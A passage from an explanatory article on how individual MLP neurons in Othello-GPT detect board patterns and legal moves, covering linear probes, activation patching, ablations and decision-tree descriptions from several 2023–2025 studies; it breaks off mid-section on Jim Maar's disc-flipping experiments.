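# Othello-GPT's MLP neurons as detectors of board state and legal moves

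## Othello-GPT and how its neurons can be read

Othello-GPT is a small neural network trained solely to predict moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer, the kind of network also used in chatbots. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves to test whether a network can learn to represent a board that never appears in its data. They found that it can, and researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute, have studied the model ever since.

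In March 2023 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, that some of the model's individual neurons respond to particular arrangements of discs. These neurons are in the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but at the time Nanda knew of no satisfying account of any language-model circuit that included them. Neurons are easier to interpret in Othello-GPT than in a language model because Othello's rules are exact, so anyone with a guess about what a neuron detects can write a short program to test it on thousands of positions.

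### What makes a move legal

Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs on its central squares. Each new disc must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means trapping an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player passes only if they cannot outflank a disc.

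The squares C0, C1, C2 and C3 lie side by side. If C0 is blank, the opponent has discs on C1 and C2, and the player about to move has one on C3, then C0 is a legal move because a disc there traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. C1 and C2 then flip. Without the disc on C3 or the one on C2, this line would no longer make C0 legal, though a line in another direction still might. Diagonals count too, so C0 is also legal if it is blank, D1 holds an opposing disc and E2 holds one of the player's own.

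A *board pattern* is a blank square followed in a straight line by one or more of their discs and then one of mine. "Mine" means the colour of the player about to move, and "theirs" means the opponent's colour. Some papers write "yours" for theirs and "empty" for blank. A square is a legal move exactly when at least one board pattern starts from it. The legal moves therefore stay the same if the colour of every disc and the player to move are both swapped.

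The examples here name squares as Nanda's posts do, with a letter for the row and a number for the column, counted from 0, so D1 is one step down and one to the right of C0. Li and colleagues also use letters for rows but count columns from 1. Othello players use letters for columns and numbers for rows, as Brian Rose's chapter *Rules and notation* explains. The square that Nanda calls C0 is therefore C1 for Li and colleagues and a3 for Othello players.

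### The model and its training

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Most later work on neurons uses the synthetic version. The network receives each game as a sequence of tokens, one for each move, from a vocabulary of 60 playable squares (the central four are full from the start). The input doesn't include the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. After each move the network produces a score, called a logit, for every possible next move, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

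On games outside its training data, the model trained on synthetic games had an illegal top choice 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the model without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The retrained model's error rate was 0.02%.

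The network has eight layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part, and its internal vectors each contain 512 numbers. Each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 16,384. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's size as 25 million parameters. It also explains that, because the training games pick legal moves at random, the ideal output gives each of K legal moves a probability of 1/K and every other move zero. The training objective therefore penalises too high a probability for a legal move as well as too low a one. With eight legal moves, each should have a log-probability of ln(1/8), or about −2.08. Nanda found values clustered near −2 for legal moves and around −11 for illegal ones, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

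The hard part is computing the board from the moves, since a disc can change colour many times in a game, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board. An ordinary program would update the board one move at a time, but a transformer with eight layers cannot take 60 steps in a row, so it has to compute the board states after all the moves in parallel.

### One neuron, written out

For each move in the sequence the network maintains a running vector of 512 numbers, the *residual stream*. It begins as an encoding of the move and its place in the game, and every layer adds to it. In a slightly simplified version of the notation of Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a layer does this:

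x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, while the MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear map called the *unembedding* converts the residual stream into one logit per move.

A single MLP neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It has an input direction w_in and an output direction w_out, each a list of 512 weights, and a bias b. Its activation is

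a = GELU(w_in · x + b)

and it adds a · w_out to the stream. (The x here is the stream after a rescaling step called LayerNorm.) GELU is a smooth switch: it leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and squashes large negative ones to almost zero, with a shallow dip below zero in between.

This is enough to build a logical AND. For example, a neuron could have a bias of −6 and input weights that contribute 3 for each of three conditions that holds (these numbers are invented): "C0 is blank", "D1 is theirs" and "E2 is mine". When all three hold, the sum is 3 and the activation is about 3. When two hold, both are 0. When one or none holds, the activation is very close to 0. The neuron is therefore active only when the whole diagonal pattern is on the board. If w_out points towards a higher score for C0, the active neuron raises the probability of the right move.

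### Finding the board inside the stream

To recognise such a neuron from its weights, researchers need to know which directions in the stream represent facts such as "D1 is theirs". They find these directions with linear probes, which are classifiers of the form softmax(Wx), trained on many positions where the true board is known. For each square, a probe has three directions, one for each possible state, and it picks the state whose direction best matches the stream. Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple because a powerful one might compute the board from the moves itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

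Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or blank. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20% at every layer, while probes with an extra nonlinear layer got down to 1.7%. It looked as if the network stored the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

Nanda suspected that black, white and blank were the wrong labels for the probes. The idea came from L5N1393 (neuron 1393 of layer 5, counting layers from zero), which was activated by colours that swapped from one turn to the next. When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to classify squares as mine, theirs or blank, accuracy in the middle layers reached 99%, compared with 75% for black, white and blank at the same point.

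Suppose the network stores the state of F5 as a number that is positive for "mine" and negative for "theirs". While a black disc stays on F5, the number is positive when Black is to move and negative when White is. A probe for "black" would therefore have to compute the exclusive-or of the number's sign and whose turn it is, which no linear function can do. A nonlinear probe can, and Nanda guessed that the earlier nonlinear probes had succeeded this way. Whether a square is blank does not depend on the turn, which is presumably why the failed linear probes still did better than chance.

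A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For that reason, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, call interventions an important check. Nanda and colleagues tested this by adding a probe direction to the residual stream at every layer to change one square, such as from theirs to mine. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. When the intervention erased a disc, the average was 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without it.

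The directions can be used to steer the model, but they may not account for everything it does. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found that the model got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also has shortcuts for crowded positions.

### Reading the weights

To interpret a neuron's input weights, w_in, Nanda reduced the three probe directions for each square to two, "mine minus theirs" and "blank minus the average of the other two", and took the cosine similarity of each with w_in. This is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. A neuron with a clearly positive value for blank at C0, a negative value for "mine minus theirs" at D1 and a positive one at E2 is a good candidate for the diagonal detector described above. It is only a candidate because the board takes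 up about a quarter of the stream's 512 dimensions, and the rest of w_in may respond to something else. To check for this, Nanda calculated what fraction of w_in the probe directions explain.

For the output side no probe is necessary. The unembedding has one vector u_m for each move m, and the logit of m is the dot product of u_m with the final stream. The stream is a sum of everything the components have added, so each logit splits into a sum as well, apart from the last LayerNorm. The neuron's own share is

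a · (w_out · u_m)

Interpretability researchers call this *direct logit attribution*. The formula leaves out indirect effects, such as how a neuron in layer 5 can change what the neurons in layers 6 and 7 do. It describes a layer 7 neuron more fully because that neuron has no later layers to affect.

Either reading can mislead. Nanda at one point mistook some layer 4 neurons for ones that compute whether a square is blank, because each neuron's output weights lined up with the probe's "blank" direction for a single square. They lined up mostly because the neurons write to the scores of moves. Only a blank square can be a legal move, so the blank directions overlap heavily with the unembedding. The neurons' output weights lined up even more closely with the unembedding vectors, at cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. The network has also mostly computed which squares are blank long before layer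 4, which is easy because a square is blank unless someone has played there. Nanda and colleagues could tell blank from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention step.

### Testing a reading

Researchers can form a hypothesis about what a neuron does from its weights, then test it with experiments on the running model. *Activation patching* uses two similar inputs, such as two games that differ only in the last move, chosen so that a particular square is legal in one and illegal in the other. The experimenter copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how much this closes the gap between the two runs' logits for that square. *Ablation* replaces an activation with zero, its average, or its value on another input to see what the model does worse without it.

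Ablation results from this model may understate a component's role. Li and colleagues' training code used dropout, which zeroes random activations during training and so favours redundancy. If several components can do the same job, removing one may change very little, even if that component normally does the job.

A neuron is *monosemantic* if it responds to one feature and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons are usually explained by *superposition*, in which a network with more features than dimensions stores the features as overlapping directions, causing some interference between them. Nanda was unsure how much Othello-GPT would need superposition. The model may well be larger than its task requires, in which case each feature could have its own neuron, but all 16,384 neurons write to a residual stream with only 512 dimensions.

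Several papers measure how well a neuron matches a pattern with an *F1 score*. They treat the neuron as a classifier that predicts the pattern whenever its activation exceeds a threshold. Precision P is the share of those predictions that are correct, recall R is the share of the pattern's appearances that the neuron detects, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). A neuron that makes no false predictions but misses half the cases scores 0.67. Accuracy would overrate almost any neuron, because a given pattern is absent from most positions and even a neuron that never activated would be correct nearly every time. Nanda and colleagues faced the same imbalance when they probed for the discs that had just flipped, usually a small part of the board, and they also reported F1, which peaked at about 0.97.

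## Single neurons examined closely, 2023–2024

Nanda arrived at L5N1393 indirectly. He first checked which layers write directly to the scores of legal moves, and found that the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention part of layer 7 mattered most. He then tried to interpret the attention patterns but got stuck, so he turned to activation patching, which allows a much narrower question. Patching uses pairs of similar inputs, which are awkward to make in Othello because changing an early move can make later ones illegal. Nanda therefore took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0. C0 was a legal next move after H0 but not after G0.

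He then copied activations from the H0 run into the G0 run and measured how far C0's logit recovered:

recovered share = (L_patched − L_G0run) / (L_H0run − L_G0run)

Each L is the logit of C0. A value of 0 means that the copied activation made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the whole score. When Nanda patched whole layers, the MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects. The MLP of layer 4 and the attention of layer 7 had smaller effects, and the rest had no noticeable effect.

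Nanda also compared each neuron's direct contribution to C0's logit in the two runs. Only about ten neurons differed much. Two of them were in the MLP of layer 7, which had seemed irrelevant. Their contributions differed by +2.43 and −2.47, which almost exactly cancel, so patching the whole layer could not have revealed them. He found this bizarre and left it unexplained.

Patching all 16,384 neurons one at a time would have been too slow, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the runs. He first replaced single neurons' values in the H0 run with their values from the G0 run. No single neuron was necessary, although those in layer 7 mattered a little. Then he did the reverse, copying single neurons' values from the H0 run into the G0 run. Several had a clear effect, and L5N1393 alone recovered about 75% of C0's score.

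The two results are compatible. If several neurons raise C0's score, restoring one may be enough to recover most of the score, while removing one leaves the others still raising it. Training with dropout encourages this kind of redundancy. Because several neurons could each recover a large part of the same score, the 75% figure does not measure L5N1393's share of the total contribution.

The neuron's effect was also larger than its direct contribution to the logit, so some of the effect must have passed through later layers. Nanda found that patching the neuron changed some neurons in layer 6. In layer 7, each of the unpatched runs had one dominant neuron that strongly lowered C0's score, and both neurons were much weaker in the patched run. Some of the recovery therefore came from a reaction that occurs in neither unpatched run. He guessed that this reaction was a mechanism for coping with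 dropout, then examined the neuron itself.

### What L5N1393 detects

Nanda hypothesized that L5N1393 is active when C0 is blank, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. On the diagonal that runs down and to the right from C0, this is the shortest pattern that makes C0 a legal move, because a disc there would trap the opponent's disc on D1 between two of the player's own.

The rule describes only one of the 16 board patterns that make C0 legal. Six run along the row, four down the column, one up the column, four along the same diagonal as the rule's pattern and one along the other diagonal. For example, if D1 and E2 are both theirs and F3 is mine, C0 is legal but the board doesn't match the rule.

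The rule fits the pair of games that led to the neuron. The 30th disc belongs to the opponent of the player about to move, so it counts as theirs. G0, F1 and E2 lie on one diagonal, so an opposing disc on G0 can flip E2 from mine to theirs. H0 is not in line with E2, and neither G0 nor H0 is in line with D1. If the rule is right, E2 is the only one of its three squares that could have differed between the two runs.

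Nanda's first clue to the rule had come from the positions that activated the neuron most. He ran the model on 50 games, or 3,000 moves, took the 30 moves with the highest activations and averaged the boards. D1 was theirs and E2 was mine every time. But the top 1% of activations is weak evidence of what the neuron does on other moves, and the 30 boards were probably not independent, since the neuron was often active on several moves of the same game. The average also hid the third condition, because Nanda had coded theirs as 1, blank as 0 and mine as −1, so a square that was always blank averaged 0, as did one that was equally often mine and theirs.

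That condition came from the input weights, which pointed towards blank at C0, theirs at D1 and mine at E2. The probe directions for the whole board explained 64% of the input weights, whereas these 124 directions would explain only about 24% of a random vector. The neuron clearly reads the board, but 36% of its input weights remain unexplained. Nanda called the analysis deliberately rough, partly because he hadn't made the probe directions orthogonal and so might have counted some overlaps twice.

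The neuron's output weights fit the rule less well. Direct logit attribution showed that the neuron raises C0's score a lot, as expected, but also raises D1's a little. Nanda had no explanation for the increase at D1, which is occupied whenever the rule holds and so can't be a legal move.

*othello gpt 0* (2025) describes a replication on a smaller model, a newly trained transformer with 6 million parameters that plays on a 6×6 board. It has a neuron of the same type, L5N415, whose input weights match "F2 blank, F3 theirs, F4 mine" and whose output weights raise F2's score. In this model, the unembedding vector for a move also overlaps with the probe directions for the pattern that usually makes the move legal: blank on the square itself, theirs on its neighbour and mine on the one beyond. A neuron that raises a move's score therefore also slightly changes the probes' readings on nearby squares,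 which the post suggests is why the probes become less accurate after the middle of layer 5. Similar overlaps might account for the small boost to D1, but the post doesn't establish this. It reports an overlap between a move and its neighbours' colours, whereas the boost to D1 involves the scores of two different moves.

The most demanding test was a histogram of the neuron's activations, with separate bars for positions with and without the diagonal pattern. If the neuron detected only the pattern, the two groups should have separated fairly cleanly. Almost all the high activations did come from positions with the pattern, but many other positions with the pattern had negative activations. The pattern thus seems necessary but not sufficient for strong activation, so the neuron has high precision as a detector of the pattern but not high recall.

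Nanda's best guess was that the neuron is roughly monosemantic but detects something narrower than his rule. The unexplained part of the input weights could reflect a further condition. He suggested looking at the positions where the pattern is present and the activation is lowest, refining the rule until the histogram separated better, and then ablating the neuron to see whether the effect matched. He did none of this himself and invited others to finish it.

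Even a clean histogram would not have proved that a neuron was monosemantic, because the neuron might also respond to something so rare that it never appears in the sample, or appears so seldom that it looks like noise. It is also unclear how much the groups can overlap for a monosemantic neuron. Nanda thought the useful criterion was whether the stray activations help the model predict moves or contribute nothing on average.

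### Neurons that write to a single move

L5N1393 did not appear to be unusual. Nanda looked at the most activating positions for other neurons and found several in layers 5 and 6 with equally clear arrangements of mine and theirs. He also averaged every neuron's activation over the middle moves of 100 games. A few neurons in each layer had averages far above the rest, with the largest in layers 6 and 7. He applied direct logit attribution to the neurons with an average above 0.2 and found that many affected the score of one move and hardly any other. Some in layer 7 appeared to specialise in the first move of the game.

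These sparse connections make the neurons much easier to study, because a neuron that raises only C0's score presumably relates to whether C0 is legal. But the connections don't show what activates the neuron. The 0.2 threshold was arbitrary, and selecting for a high average favours neurons that are active often over those that respond to rare patterns. Nanda got the core results in about 20 hours as an experiment in doing research quickly. He was confident in the main findings, expected errors in the details and noted that he hadn't looked at the neurons systematically. Singh and colleagues later automated the search, using decision trees that predict a neuron's activation from the board.

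### Neurons that seemed to detect blank squares

Nanda mistook some layer 4 neurons for blank-square detectors, on evidence that had looked just as convincing. Both the output weights and the most activating positions appeared to support that reading. For many layer 4 neurons, one particular square was blank in the most activating positions and some of its neighbours were filled. But a neuron that detects board patterns would give the same result, since every board pattern starts with a blank square next to a filled one.

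The neurons write to the move scores, and the probe's blank directions overlap with the unembedding. Nanda thought this overlap probably arose because he had trained the probe on the stream after layer 6. By then the stream already contains scores for the next move, and a high score for a square is good evidence that the square is blank, so the probe could have learned to read the scores as well as blankness itself. Nanda also considered that the overlap might exist because the network uses the blank directions to help set the scores.

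Nanda and colleagues then found that the network computes blankness mainly in the first attention step, where attention only has to carry each move forward to later positions. They tested this on the weights by passing the vector that encodes a move through the matrices with which a first-layer attention head copies information, then comparing the result with the probe's blank direction for the same square. For the best-matching head, the cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares. It is strongly negative because the head's output marks a square as played, while the probe's direction represents blank. The probe's accuracy at telling blank from filled squares rose from 76.8% to 98.9% across this attention step, before any MLP had run.

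The running model's behavior matched the analysis of its weights. Nanda and colleagues built 4,569 pairs of partial games, one with the move A4 and one with a different legal move in its place, and measured how much each first-layer head changed the probe's reading of A4. Some heads responded only when the player about to move had played A4, and others only when the opponent had.

A few neurons do help with blank squares, but they are in layer 0 rather than layer 4. Lin and colleagues studied the same model in 2024, and one of their notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, reports that attention handles earlier moves. One head mostly carries information from one move back, another from two moves back, and others appear to cover the rest of the game. For the move just played, the layer 0 MLP has one neuron for each playable square. L0N1442, for example, is active only when someone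 plays B3, and its output marks B3 as not blank.

Lin and colleagues found these neurons by going through one game and identifying, at each move, the neuron that wrote most strongly against "blank" for the square just played. They required its contribution to be more than 100 times the layer's average, then checked by hand that the same neurons responded to the same squares in 20 games. The existence of such neurons is compatible with the 98.9% figure. A probe that missed only the square just played would be wrong about one playable square in 60, or 1.7%, so these neurons could still have a role even if the gap after attention is small. It isn't clear why they are needed, though, because the encoding of the latest move already identifies the square. Lin and colleagues suggested that the network had spare capacity and stored the information twice.

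The smaller model shows similar duplication. *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes an attention head in layer 2 that detects whether the move D5 has been played and marks the square as filled or blank, even though the model has already computed which squares are blank in its first layer.

### Flipped discs

Computing who owns each disc is harder, because ownership depends on every flip since the disc was placed. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. They found this as a probe direction in the residual stream, not in a single neuron, and any number of attention heads and neurons could contribute to that direction.

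The F1 score of the "flipped" probe rose from 0.75 at layer 0 to 0.95 at layer 3 and peaked at 0.97 at layer 5. To test whether the network uses this direction, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the direction for its square, to simulate the flip not happening. The model's predictions then had an average of 0.486 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 1.686 without the intervention. The direction therefore affects the predictions, but less reliably than the mine and theirs directions, where interventions had reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

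A simple program would also track flips, since the current board is the previous board plus the latest changes. The network can't apply these changes one move at a time, and Nanda and colleagues regarded the direction as a hint about a method they had not yet worked out.

A later post, *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, reports monosemantic neurons that are active when particular discs need to flip. Its author tried to sort all of them, then ablated every neuron except the relevant ones. The model no longer flipped discs correctly, so the neurons that looked interpretable were not enough by themselves.

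### L1N421, a neuron that updates the board

In another note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, Lin and colleagues traced one such update through the network. L1N421 acts while the network is still computing the board, earlier than L5N1393, which uses the computed board to raise the score of a move.

They looked for a square whose owner the network computes between one layer and the next. Early in one game, the probe gave C4 about equal probabilities of being "mine" or "theirs" after layer 0, and correctly classified it as "theirs" after layer 1. Layer 1's MLP caused most of this change, and a handful of its neurons stood out. One was L1N421, whose output weights push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

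These three squares lie directly below A4, which is on the top edge, and L1N421 became active because A4 had just been played. To the player about to move, that disc and any discs it flipped belong to the opponent. If the move trapped discs in the column below, those squares should now be the opponent's too.

Lin and colleagues then checked 50 games. In 44 of them, L1N421 was active when A4 was played. The six exceptions were the only games in which B4 or C4 was still blank. They concluded that if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are not blank, the neuron moves B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". D4 needs no check because it is one of the four central squares, which are never blank.

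Lin and colleagues could partly explain how the network applies the condition on B4. L0N260, the layer 0 neuron for A4, helps activate L1N421. Another layer 0 neuron, L0N377, suppresses L1N421 more strongly, and was active in exactly the five games where A4 came before B4. If B4 has already appeared, three attention heads send L0N377 a large negative signal that keeps it off, so L1N421 can become active. They did not trace the corresponding check for C4.

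The rule is usually right, but it can fail. A disc on A4 may have flipped discs along the top row or a diagonal instead, so the column below can stay mine. This happened in seven of the 44 games. C4 was still mine in all seven and B4 in two, but L1N421 was active anyway and pushed both squares towards theirs. Later layers corrected the mistakes. The probe gave the affected squares a probability above 0.8 of being mine by layer 1 in one game, layer 3 in four and layer 4 in two. Lin and colleagues did not identify the components that made the corrections.

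L1N421 also accounts for only part of the update that led to its discovery. It contributed about 37% of the change in C4, and about 60% of its activation came from signals that someone had played A4. Multiplying the two gives 22%, in line with the estimate that the rule explains 20 to 25% of the change. Two other neurons in the same layer contributed another 30%. Like L1N421, they are active only occasionally and push several squares below A4 towards the "theirs" state.

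Lin and colleagues found the final rule by examining the same 50 games on which it holds perfectly, so those games are not an independent test. Tracing the signals supports the rule better, because it shows how the network can carry out the rule, not only that the neuron's activity matches it. Lin and colleagues conjectured that the network computes the board by adding up very many such local rules, each often right but sometimes wrong.

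## Counting the neurons and testing them by removal, 2024–2025

Nanda found L5N1393 by following a single pair of games, so it was unclear how many similar neurons the network has. In July 2024 Lin and colleagues published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on a much wider search. They looked for MLP neurons whose activity coincided with any of a set of board patterns that each make the same square a legal move. Across 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons matched their patterns with an F1 score above 0.99.

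Those 610 pattern neurons are 3.7% of the network's 16,384 MLP neurons. Most are in the second half of the network, and Lin and colleagues found no significant number in layers 0 to 2.

The same-square requirement excludes neurons that are active on every move. Almost every position has some legal move, so such a neuron matches the full set of board patterns perfectly without detecting anything. The high threshold also excludes neurons that detect something narrower than a board pattern. L5N1393 would probably fail because it is often inactive when its pattern is on the board.

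Lin and colleagues also counted 1,036 possible board patterns and found that the pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of them. Coverage rose to 90.6% when they lowered the F1 threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to patterns for more than one square. The total of 1,036 is correct for all 64 squares, but 76 of those patterns start from one of the four central squares, which are never blank, so these patterns cannot occur. If the percentages are shares of 1,036, the highest possible coverage is 92.7%, only slightly above the 90.6% reached with the looser criterion.

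A covered pattern may still have no neuron that detects it, because the F1 score applies to a neuron's whole set of patterns. Suppose a set contains a short pattern that is present in 990 positions and a long one that is present in 10 others (these numbers are invented). A neuron that is active in the 990 positions and nowhere else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.99, so

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.99) / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.995

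The neuron passes, and both patterns count as covered, although the neuron never responds to the long one. With perfect precision, F1 stays above 0.99 as long as recall is above about 98%. A neuron can therefore miss any pattern that accounts for less than 2% of its set's appearances and still pass. Patterns with five or six opposing discs in an unbroken line are the most likely to be this rare. Lin and colleagues describe a good detector as one with high recall for each individual pattern, but they report scores for whole sets.

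### Removing pattern neurons

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Lin and colleagues ablated them. For each neuron, they collected games that contained any of its patterns and measured how ablating the neuron changed the model's probabilities. In layers 3 to 6, the probability of the neuron's own square fell by 1.5% on average, while the probability of every other square rose by 0.03%.

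These are presumably percentage points, because the probabilities must add up to 1, and a 1.5-point fall spread over the 59 other squares would raise each by about 0.03 points, which would explain the small rise elsewhere. In a position with eight legal moves, each should have a probability of 12.5%, and a typical ablation would lower the affected move to 11%. The neurons promote the moves their patterns make legal, but each has only a small effect, probably because several neurons often support the same move.

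The pattern neurons in layer 7 had the opposite effect. Removing one raised the probability of its square by 15% on average. Their output weights also point strongly away from the score of their own move, so these neurons detect that a move is legal and then lower its score. Lin and colleagues suggested that this comes from the training objective, which rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. Three groups of neurons might boost a square that is legal along three lines and make its probability too high, and a layer 7 neuron could lower it again. This explanation would also fit the layer 7 neurons that Nanda had seen lowering C0's score, but nobody has tested it directly.

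The scores of legal moves build up gradually before this final correction. When Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, the top-scoring move was illegal 21.5% of the time after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the last. Lin and colleagues noticed that illegal moves next to a filled square tend to score higher than other illegal moves. They suspected that the model first learns that a legal move must have a filled neighbour, a condition that is necessary but not sufficient.

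They also found *clock neurons*, such as L0N18, whose activation depends mainly on the move number and hardly on which moves the players have made. The move number is useful because some squares are much more likely to be legal at certain stages. A new disc must touch an existing one, so players cannot reach a corner in the first five moves, and corners become common moves only later. The clock neurons appear to depend on the part of the input that encodes each move's place in the sequence. Lin and colleagues did not establish how the rest of the network uses them.

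### The bag-of-heuristics hypothesis

From these results and the rule they had found for L1N421, Lin and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT has learned a *bag of heuristics*. On this view, the network combines many independent rules, each confined to a small part of the board, instead of running one short, general algorithm. As evidence, they noted that the probe's readings of individual squares often rise and fall several times between layers 0 and 4, as would happen if imperfect rules were outweighing one another. L1N421's rule also doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, whereas a general procedure would. They could not rule out that the network also has a succinct algorithm.

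The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), took the hypothesis as a reason for caution about "world models" in neural networks. She accepted that the board representation is real and that the model uses it. But if the hypothesis is right, she argued, the representation is more like Ptolemy's epicycles than a mechanical model of the planets, because it gives good predictions without being compact or easy to adapt to new situations, such as a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT could not play on that board whatever it had learned, because it has no tokens for the extra squares.

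A comment under Lin and colleagues' post questioned the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. A program might check for legal moves with a few nested loops, but the processor running it performs a long series of local checks. If it performed them all at once, as a transformer does, the loops would not be visible and the checks would look like many unrelated rules. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description generates the list of rules.

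By that standard, the two halves of Othello-GPT's task look different. The board patterns have a very short description, since one sentence defines them all. A network with a reliable neuron for each pattern would be applying the game's exact rule, written out case by case. The word "heuristic" fits the earlier layers better, where L1N421 pushes discs towards "theirs" without checking that the move flipped them.

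Rough rules may also be close to the best this architecture allows. As another commenter explained, a transformer finishes the boards for all moves at the same layer, so it can't look up the finished board from the previous move while computing the current one. It can use only partly computed results from earlier moves.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

Lin and colleagues had planned to automate their search. Singh and colleagues, whose team included two people who had worked on the earlier report, did so in October 2025 with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the position. There were 320 possible questions, covering whether each square was mine, theirs or blank, whether the last move was played there, and whether that move flipped a disc there. The trees had a depth of 4, so each prediction depended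 on at most four answers. Singh and colleagues trained them on 6,000 games, after finding that more games improved similar trees only slightly.

They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is the true activation, â is the tree's prediction and ā is the neuron's average activation. R² is 0 for a tree that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect tree. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7.

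This figure isn't comparable with Lin and colleagues' 610. It covers only one layer, and a neuron counts if any short rule about the board or the last move explains at least 70% of the variation in its activation. However, four questions are too few for some neurons that follow a clear rule. The diagonal pattern on C0, D1 and E2 needs only three conditions, but a pattern with three opposing discs needs five. Some of the other 55% may therefore follow rules that are too long for this test. Singh and colleagues thought that the rest probably take part in computations spread over many neurons.

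Decision trees did better than a sparse linear model, which predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few features. One would expect this if the neurons compute logical ANDs, since a weighted sum can't make the effect of one condition depend on another. Each tree also translates into a readable rule, an OR of several ANDs. Singh and colleagues built a tool that takes a query such as "C0 is blank AND D1 is theirs AND E2 is mine" and returns the neurons whose rules the query satisfies.

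As a first test, they replaced each neuron that had an R² above 0.7 with its tree, in up to seven layers at once. They left out layer 7, which simple rules describe poorly. The model still predicted legal moves with high accuracy. When they removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activations, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute. But the test was easier than a full reconstruction of the model, because the neurons without a good tree kept working normally and the trees received the true board instead of the network's own computation of it.

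### Removing the neurons for one pattern

Singh and colleagues' second test was more specific. If certain neurons detect that a square is legal along a diagonal, removing them should lower the square's probability much more when that diagonal makes it legal than when a row or column does. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose one diagonal pattern and one row or column pattern, each three squares long, and randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then set the neurons whose trees matched the target pattern to zero, both in positions with only the target pattern and in positions with only the control.

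The effect was clearest for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block:

| Effect of removing the neurons | Target pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the square's logit | 1.854 | 0.682 |
| Average fall in its probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases below 10% of the original probability | 0.344 | 0.079 |
| Cases below 5% of the original probability | 0.239 | 0.040 |
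| Cases below 1% of the original probability | 0.077 | 0.0076 |

The neurons clearly matter more for the pattern they match, by a factor ranging from two for the average probability to ten for the strictest threshold. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing weaker results there. With all 60 squares, the shares below 1% were 0.058 and 0.015, a factor of about four. Even in the best case, more than 92% of target positions stayed above 1%, so Singh and colleagues concluded that the model must have other ways of predicting these moves. Some of the squares may also have been legal along a third line, since the selection excluded only the control pattern.

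The ablations barely changed the model's accuracy at predicting legal moves, which fell from 99.995% to 99.8% for the 48 squares. This is partly because of how Singh and colleagues defined accuracy. If a position has K legal moves, the prediction counts as correct if no illegal move is among the K highest scores. In one of their examples, ablation cut the logit of D1, a legal move, from 8.56 to 4.05, but the prediction still counted as correct because the illegal moves scored only about 2.19.

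A fall of 4.51 in a logit divides a move's odds by about 90. If D1 had been one of eight legal moves with equal scores, its probability would have dropped from 12.5% to about 0.16%. The model would almost never play D1, but the model's accuracy would be unchanged. In another example, D1 fell to 2.60, barely above the illegal moves, and still counted as correct. The prediction counted as wrong only when D1 fell to 1.61, below some of the illegal moves.

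### Keeping only the disc-flipping neurons

A harsher test came earlier in 2025, when Jim Maar tried and failed to isolate the disc-flipping neurons. His first example was promising. In one game, layer 1 had to change D3 from "mine" to "theirs", and a single neuron, L1N1411, was responsible for the change. Its input weights suggested that it activates when the opponent has just played on F5, G6 or H7 and trapped a line of discs between that square and C2, which the opponent already held.

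Maar then wrote a rule for every case of this type. Each rule specified a square that was theirs, a direction and the number of my discs, from one to six, that the move would flip. He assigned a neuron to a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. The GELU function's minimum is about -0.17, so he took a difference of this size to suggest that the neuron switched from negative to positive.

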